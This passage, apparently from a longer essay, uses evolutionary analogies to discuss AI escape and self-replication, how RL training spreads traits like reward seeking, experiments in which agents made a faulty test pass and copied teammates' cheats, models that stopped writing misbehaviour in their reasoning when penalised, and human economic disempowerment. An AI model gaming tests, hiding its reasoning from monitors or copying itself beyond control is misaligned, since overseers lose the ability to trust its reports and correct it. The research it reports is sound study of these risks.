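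Whether AI can leave human control and keep reproducing is an empirical question. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and another in which they broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that such abilities could make the ecological scenario possible. Boudry does not discuss these studies in the response. The studies show that AI systems can already copy themselves, but a lineage would also have to find computing power, avoid removal and pass on useful changes over many generations. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to find such a lineage outside a laboratory, or show what stops one from forming.

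The two sides also disagree about testing. Developers can't fully explain how large models work, so they mostly judge them by what they do. Müller and colleagues warn that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures, and statistics support them. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an AI performing a million similar tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, without any knowledge of genetics. That is true, but a flaw in a widely copied model might harm people in a thousand cities at once, which a single dangerous dog can't do.

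Boudry's dispute with Müller and colleagues about deception is partly about words. Boudry reserves the term for an agent that gains something by misleading others. A moth with false eyes on its wings qualifies, although it understands nothing, because the false eyes helped its ancestors leave more descendants. He argues that a language model that lies has nothing comparable at stake and is only producing text that fits the situation, as it would when writing declarations of love in a romance. Müller and colleagues care more about the leverage that a convincing lie gives an AI over people. A person who acts on the lie loses just as much under either definition. Experiments can answer the separate question of whether AI that misleads people gets copied more often than honest AI.

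Evidence alone can't settle how cautious to be. Müller and colleagues think governments should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible, because waiting for certainty could be fatal. Boudry objects that excessive caution also kills people. He cites the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most important practical measure.

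### What training selects for

Developers now train most leading models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, a grader scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is close to breeding, since humans choose the scoring criteria. But as Darwin noted, breeders often change traits they weren't selecting for, and AI developers do too.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how such a trait spreads and arrived at the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use for the same purpose. For any trait visible in a model's answers, one step of training changes its average level by

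Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the answers that training makes more likely also tend to show the trait.

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user. The hints are usually right, so answers that agree with them score well, and one step of training makes those answers 10% more likely. Now 33% of the answers agree with the hint, even though nobody rewarded agreement itself, and the model may keep agreeing when the user is wrong.

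Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simple simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. When they rewarded only quality, a trait that tended to occur in good answers became more common, and one that tended to occur in bad answers became rarer. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with hints, rewarding only correct answers. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured change in how much incorrect hints swayed the model. This confirms the mechanism, but the model was tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much the mechanism matters in the largest systems.

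On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research published a broader effort, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work everywhere. A trick for one type of arithmetic problem earns a reward only on those problems, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn one in every task, so the habit may spread even if it was rare at first. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a simplified mathematical model.

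Results from real models are mixed. Apollo and OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that later versions from one OpenAI training run sided more with their grader, and less with users or developers, than earlier versions did. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce this trait.

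Punishment can also have side effects. In a 2025 experiment that several of these debates draw on, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it. This is a small-scale example of what the escape argument describes, and it happened while humans fully controlled what got copied.

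So domestication offers less protection than the comparison with dogs suggests, because developers can breed in bad traits without noticing. But these traits spread because they earn reward, and none of the experiments shows a trait spreading because it helps an AI reproduce. Developers who find such a trait can also change the reward or go back to an earlier version.

### How cheating spreads between agents

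Behaviour can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the supplied tests contained a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass that test. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

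In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. The table shows results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several experiments, so small differences mean little.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
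|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record showed only honest work | 4% |
| Record showed an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record showed an accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission, which would explain why the same cheat spread much more when the record listed it as accepted. Vaid adds that agents saw in the record a method that worked, which would explain why many copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected.

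He then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. The planted cheater probably didn't cause all of the spread, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

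In these experiments, behaviour spread between models as habits spread among people, while the models themselves neither reproduced nor changed. But cultural traits can also evolve by natural selection, and the models copied some ways of working far more than others. Companies may control which models exist and still have little control over the habits that models pick up from one another.

The habit didn't last well, however. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, barely above the 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. To be passed on lastingly, this kind of cheating would have to be kept in a more durable memory or enter the training data of later models.

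Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This supports Boudry's side by showing that a very capable model can resist this temptation. The result may not hold for all Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

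### Copies that act as one

AI systems might also displace humans by cooperating unusually well with one another. In 2010 Carl Shulman made this argument about whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. An employer could copy such a mind thousands of times. Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, and he called these groups superorganisms.

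A person usually has strong reasons to avoid death, even if dying would help their employer. An AI copy that shared its goals with a thousand others might accept deletion, because the others would carry on its work. The group could also save a trusted copy and keep restarting from it. Each restart would remove any disloyalty that had developed since the copy was saved, much as a body that grows from a single cell doesn't inherit its parents' tumours.

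If such a group began to reproduce as a unit, with little internal conflict, this would be a fraternal transition. Humans would be outside it, like the microbes that took no part in earlier transitions. Shulman thought superorganisms could override human values, although their ability to coordinate might also help solve global problems.

Today's AI models are as easy to copy as brain emulations would be, but identical copies don't necessarily share a purpose. Copies of one model may work for rival companies at the same time, following different instructions. In Vaid's experiments, most of the agents were copies of a single model, and whether they followed the rules depended heavily on what each had just seen. To form a superorganism, copies would need to keep the same goals in all their different situations, and competition between owners currently works against that.

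### Living alongside AI

AI could also become very powerful without absorbing or replacing humans. The two might avoid each other, or AI might be indifferent to people and have little effect on them. Ecologists expect two competitors to coexist if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. For instance, if AI ran short of chips long before it ran short of land, it would leave farms alone. AI that could use almost any land for solar panels would be more dangerous, even if it had no wish to harm anyone.

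People could keep a niche by doing things AI doesn't do or by living where it has no reason to go. But such a niche might last only until AI had a use for it, like the refuge mules had on small southern farms.

Humans would be in a better position if they and AI kept benefiting each other. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to study when natural selection would favour AI that helps people. An AI that uses resources to help people has fewer left for copying itself. If the benefits reach everyone, AI lineages that help nobody share in them and multiply faster.

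Lo and Zhao find a way round this problem in the fact that copies of one AI can all fail together, for example if they share a flaw or a data centre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selfish copies triple in a normal year and helpful copies double. On average, one year in ten brings a failure that destroys every copy, after which people restore all the helpful ones and none of the selfish ones. If a fraction *f* of a lineage's copies are helpful, the lineage grows in the long run by an average yearly factor of

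(3 − *f*)^0.9 × *f*^0.1.

A lineage grows fastest when *f* is 0.3, multiplying by about 2.17 a year. An entirely helpful lineage multiplies by 1.87, and an entirely selfish one dies out at the first failure. Natural selection then favours some helpfulness as insurance, even if no AI cares about people.

The insurance loses its value if people can't tell helpful AI from selfish AI, or if AI can recover on its own. In the example, selection stops favouring helpful copies once a quarter of the selfish ones can recover without human help. People may also fail to do their part, because checking which AI deserves help takes effort and those who don't check still benefit.

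Even when selection favours some helpfulness, it may favour too little for humans to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, selfish AI activity harms people, and the harm grows as the ratio of AI to people rises. As the human population declines, it can restore fewer AI systems, so AI gains less from helping people, which can speed up the decline. But if AI can't restore itself at all, its numbers fall along with ours, the harm shrinks, and AI can't drive the human population to zero.

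## Which conditions for absorption hold between humans and AI

At the end of 2026, AI could not last long without people. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, most power grids would probably fail within weeks, and the data centres they power would stop too. People managed without AI until a few years ago. For now, AI depends on people much more than they depend on it, but that could change quickly if AI finds other ways to get what people supply.

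### What people supply

| What AI needs | Who supplies it at the end of 2026 | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Research on better AI | Human researchers, with growing help from AI | AI researchers |
| Chips | A long chain of specialised firms and their staff | Automated factories, which people would have to build first |
| Power and repairs | Engineers, electricians, miners and builders | Robots that can cope with unfamiliar places |
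| Data | People who write, record and rate things | Problems and records that AI generates |
| Legal authority | Owners, directors, officials and courts | A change in the law |
| Judgement about goals | Managers, customers and voters | AI, if people hand over the decisions |

The evidence of replacement is strongest for research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work by a small team from METR, which evaluates AI systems. The team studied internal test results, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent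 further speed-up over the next year. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how one analyses the tests, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts in November mainly because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. The surprise is a good reason to take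 the new evidence seriously, but it also shows that the model, which they still partly rely on, was badly wrong.

Office work in general shows a smaller change with a less certain cause. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The shortfall comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off, much as farmers at first reduced their number of working horses by breeding too few replacements. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. However, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while the share across the whole economy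 hardly changed. Interest rates alone would not easily explain that difference, though the same industries may have overhired the most during the pandemic.

The consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, are more optimistic. They think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. They expect much of the growth in healthcare and construction, which involve a lot of physical work. They also expect growth in management, but those jobs would offer displaced workers little security if Lifland and colleagues are right about white-collar work.

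Robots are much further from replacing people than software is. Factories have more than four million industrial robots, mostly doing repetitive tasks in places designed for them, while the world has about 3.5 billion human workers. A commenter on the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* imagines robots that can do any job at a twentieth of the human cost, built at a rate of 100 million a year, slightly more than the world's output of cars. Even at that rate, it would take 35 years to build one robot for every worker, or about 12 years if each robot worked three shifts. Chips are another bottleneck, because one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

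Unlike labour, data may need to be supplied only once. A developer with a copy of a textbook no longer needs its author. Developers still need fresh data when a model has to learn about new events or people's current preferences.

Legal authority is harder to copy, because AI can't own a company or sign a contract in its own name. But one person can sign whatever an AI prepares for a thousand companies, and a legislature could remove the requirement for a human.

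People therefore still supply things that AI can't easily get elsewhere, above all physical work and legal authority. But AI depends on humanity as a whole much more than on most individuals. The chip and power industries employ a small fraction of the world's workers, although those workers in turn depend on farmers, doctors and teachers.

### Why gains from trade may not pay a living wage

By the keep-or-replace comparison, an older agent is safe as long as the newcomer can't get a better return by using the same resources for something else. The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that people could pass this test even if AI became better than them at everything, because each side gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least.

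Suppose that in an hour a machine running AI can produce 100 designs or carry out 10 inspections, while a person can produce one design or carry out one inspection. The machine gives up 10 designs for every inspection, and the person gives up only one. If the machine's owner gives the person five designs for an inspection, both sides gain, because the owner gives up five designs instead of ten and the person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one.

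The wage in this example depends on how scarce the machines are. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AI as capable as people would face the same kind of constraint as skilled workers, such as a professor who can't teach while working on an assembly line. If machines are scarce and a design sells for $5, the six minutes a machine spends on an inspection cost its owner $50 in lost designs, so the owner would pay a person up to $50 an hour to do inspections.

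Now suppose that anyone can run another machine for $10 an hour. The machine does an hour of a person's inspections in six minutes, which costs $1, so nobody will pay a person more than $1 an hour. Even so, the person is as skilled as before and still has a comparative advantage in inspections.

Competition would also push the price of a design down to about 10 cents, so $1 would buy ten designs, as $50 did before. But people need food and housing, which may not become cheaper if the same land and energy could run more AI.

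A person needs little energy from food but a lot of land to grow it. Food supplies a person with about 120 watts, less than a single advanced AI chip uses. Growing that food takes far more energy from the sun, because crops turn only a small part of sunlight into food. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. If solar panels on that land yielded 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, they would supply 20 kilowatts, enough for 10 to 20 chips.

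For now, there is enough land to support both people and chips. At the same yield, solar farms covering an area the size of Germany could match all the electricity the world now uses, and the Sahara is about 25 times as large. People also feed themselves from farms they own, so AI doesn't pay for their upkeep. Human upkeep would start to count against people if AI grew enormously, or if companies that no longer needed human workers could outbid everyone else for land.

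Past automation didn't lead to this. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines took over old ones. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) accepts that wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push them below what people need to survive. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, while AGI could learn the new tasks as well.

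*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep some horses for entertainment, but that "no iron law of economics" guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay enough. This is the right reading of comparative advantage. The theory shows that trade can make both sides better off than they would be without it, but it doesn't show whether either side can live on the proceeds.

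Rising wages would be only weak reassurance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) includes a simplified model in which wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, because people become scarce in the tasks that remain, but then collapse before AI has taken over everything. A healthy job market in 2026 is as consistent with this path as with the optimistic one.

### Trading with ants

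*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants have plenty to offer humans, in reply to people who dismiss trade with a much more powerful AI because humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks behind walls or leave a kitchen when asked. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, and that $5 worth of sugar would be a fair daily wage. For that, the colony could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour.

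She thinks people don't make such deals with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what the job is or promise them sugar for doing it, and an ant may lack the memory to keep its side of a bargain. Humans and AI don't face this communication obstacle, since they can already talk to each other.

Grace is right about the obstacle, and her argument shows that a large gap in power doesn't by itself make the weaker side useless. But being able to communicate doesn't make the stronger side want what the weaker side offers. She acknowledges that AI may eventually do everything people can, whereas ants will probably keep some abilities that humans lack. People could still offer to stay out of the way. They would lose little by doing so, and AI would avoid a fight. The value of that offer to AI depends on how much trouble people could otherwise cause.

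A bargain also lasts only if both sides expect to lose by breaking it, and the stronger side may prefer to take what it wants rather than trade for it. Colonists could talk to the people whose land they wanted, and often traded with them for years, but took the land once they were strong enough.

Keeping another kind of agent doesn't require communicating with it either. Grace mentions that farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400, and beekeepers get honey without negotiating with bees. But people, unlike livestock, can talk, which would give them a chance to influence the terms on which they are kept.

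### Contact without shared inheritance

Humans and AI are in close contact, and people are already changing how they live because of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon take over, which would make people more dependent on AI even before it outperformed them. The shortage of entry-level jobs could have a similar effect, since young people can't learn from routine work they never do. Human dependence on AI can therefore grow within a few years, without genetic change.

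Contact between humans and AI may become one-sided. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a growing share of communication to be between AI systems. People could come to rely on AI for nearly everything while a shrinking share of AI activity involved them.

The condition with the best experimental support is that both partners pass to the next generation together. This does not hold between humans and AI, because companies replace AI models on schedules unrelated to human reproduction. That would change if children inherited their parents' AI, but no country requires this and nothing in the present market favours it. Absorption in the strict biological sense is therefore unlikely under current arrangements, even if people become completely dependent on AI.

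### Whether humans and AI share a fate

Other ties could partly replace shared inheritance. AI companies need paying customers, and their owners and managers are people who want to live well. Governments can tax or close the companies. While these ties last, an AI business that ruins its customers also damages itself.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that such ties are weaker than they look. They describe gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence that could happen without a rebellion or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They say people keep economies and governments working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. The second source of influence is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

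In the United States, workers' pay has stayed around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies serve people largely because people have money, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. If AI did that work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI.

People would not necessarily become poorer at first. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same. Everyone might feel secure, but workers would command a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at that stage to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand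 nor influence.

Governments might change in a similar way. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. A state that taxed AI profits and defended itself with machines would have less reason to do so. People might still vote, but if a government ignored them, they could put little pressure on it by withholding work, taxes or military service.

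Culture has had its own safeguard, because an ideology that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems pass to one another would not be limited in this way. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and mostly harmless example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

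In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse in this scenario, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over technology. They may do so before AI is powerful enough to justify it, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity".

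This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Lifland and colleagues give a small example of such feedback, since their prediction led them to call for an industry-wide pause. The scenario also includes somewhat more opposition than Jedlička suggests. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people could use the state and public opinion to protect their economic power, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both.

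Timing may decide which side is right. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance that would succeed in 2027 might fail ten years later. Conflict also doesn't always restrain a technology. Jedlička himself describes how the success of the atomic bomb project led governments to put more money into military science.

Competition between countries could also weaken the tie. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article from 2023, describes two hypothetical AI-run states in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state prioritizes their comfort, and the other spends less on them and more on growth. The second becomes more powerful and may take over the first. If caring for its people slowed the first state's growth from 20% a year to 18%, the second state's economy would be about 2.3 times as large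 after 50 years.

But the handicap need not last. An economy that grew tenfold could provide the same standard of living with 1% of its output instead of 10%. The kinder state would keep falling further behind only if its people claimed a constant share of a growing economy, or if the land they lived on became very valuable for something else.

For now, people limit conflict with AI mostly by controlling it, much as a host restrains its symbionts. That control depends on people staying in charge of the machines and institutions, so it could disappear along with the other ties. Broad ownership of AI companies might last longer than wages, because shareholders still have an income after losing their jobs. But that income depends on courts and governments continuing to enforce shareholders' rights.

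### What humans need and AI does not

Refuges last longest where the newcomer has no use for what is there. Humans need breathable air, fresh water, food and a narrow range of temperatures. AI needs chips, electricity, metals and a way to get rid of heat. The Scientific American article presents this difference as a reason for some hope and suggests that machines might leave for the outer planets, where they could mine and collect solar energy, and leave the Earth to people.

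Machines don't need oxygen, which gives them little reason to protect it, and they might do slightly better without it because it corrodes metal. Heat is a more realistic danger. If humans and AI together used about 60 times as much energy as the world does today, and got it from nuclear fission or fusion, the waste heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That alone could eventually warm the planet by roughly 2°C.

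Land and energy are the main things that humans and AI both need. The first data centres in space would do little to reduce this overlap if building on Earth remained cheaper. Moving some machines to space would also not protect people from the machines still on Earth.

People might also find ways to keep supporting themselves. *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sport and companionship as work in which customers may prefer a human. Most of those customers are human, so this work lasts only while people have money to spend. People shut out of an AI economy could also go on farming, building and trading with one another if they kept enough land, tools and skills. A tenant might quickly lose that option if the landlord could earn more from solar panels, so owning land matters as much as any human ability.

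### Design, foresight and speed

Unlike every earlier newcomer, AI has designers, who can build in dependence on people, for example by requiring human approval before a system copies itself or buys more computing power. But design also speeds up the search for substitutes. A cicada could not replace its failing bacterium until a suitable fungus happened to come along, whereas companies pay engineers to find ways to do without human labour.

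Designers could also try to make AI care about people, so that it might support them even if they contributed nothing. People protect whales and keep retired horses because they care about them, whereas cyanobacteria had no attitude to the microbes they poisoned. Such care could matter more than any of the biological conditions, but it is also the hardest to rely on. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher with human goals. Even an AI that sincerely cared about people might value their happiness but not their freedom. It might then treat them as a loving owner can treat a dog, deciding where it lives and whether it has puppies.

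Unlike microbes, people can also foresee how a partnership might affect their descendants and set terms before they become dependent. They could spread ownership of AI widely or reserve some essential work for humans. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by the economist Gene Sperling to use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Such jobs could keep people in work, but they would not make AI depend on people. Terms would be harder to enforce than to set, because an agreement that people make while AI depends on them may have to hold after it no longer does.

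The speed of the change makes careful bargaining harder. The merger behind mitochondria probably took hundreds of millions of years, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over its own research within about a year. Human genes will hardly change in that time. Laws, habits and skills can change much faster, though legislatures often take years to pass laws.

Physical construction is slow too. A large chip factory typically takes several years to build and equip. AI could therefore take over its own research while people still ran the factories and power stations it depended on. During those years, people would have a lot to bargain with.
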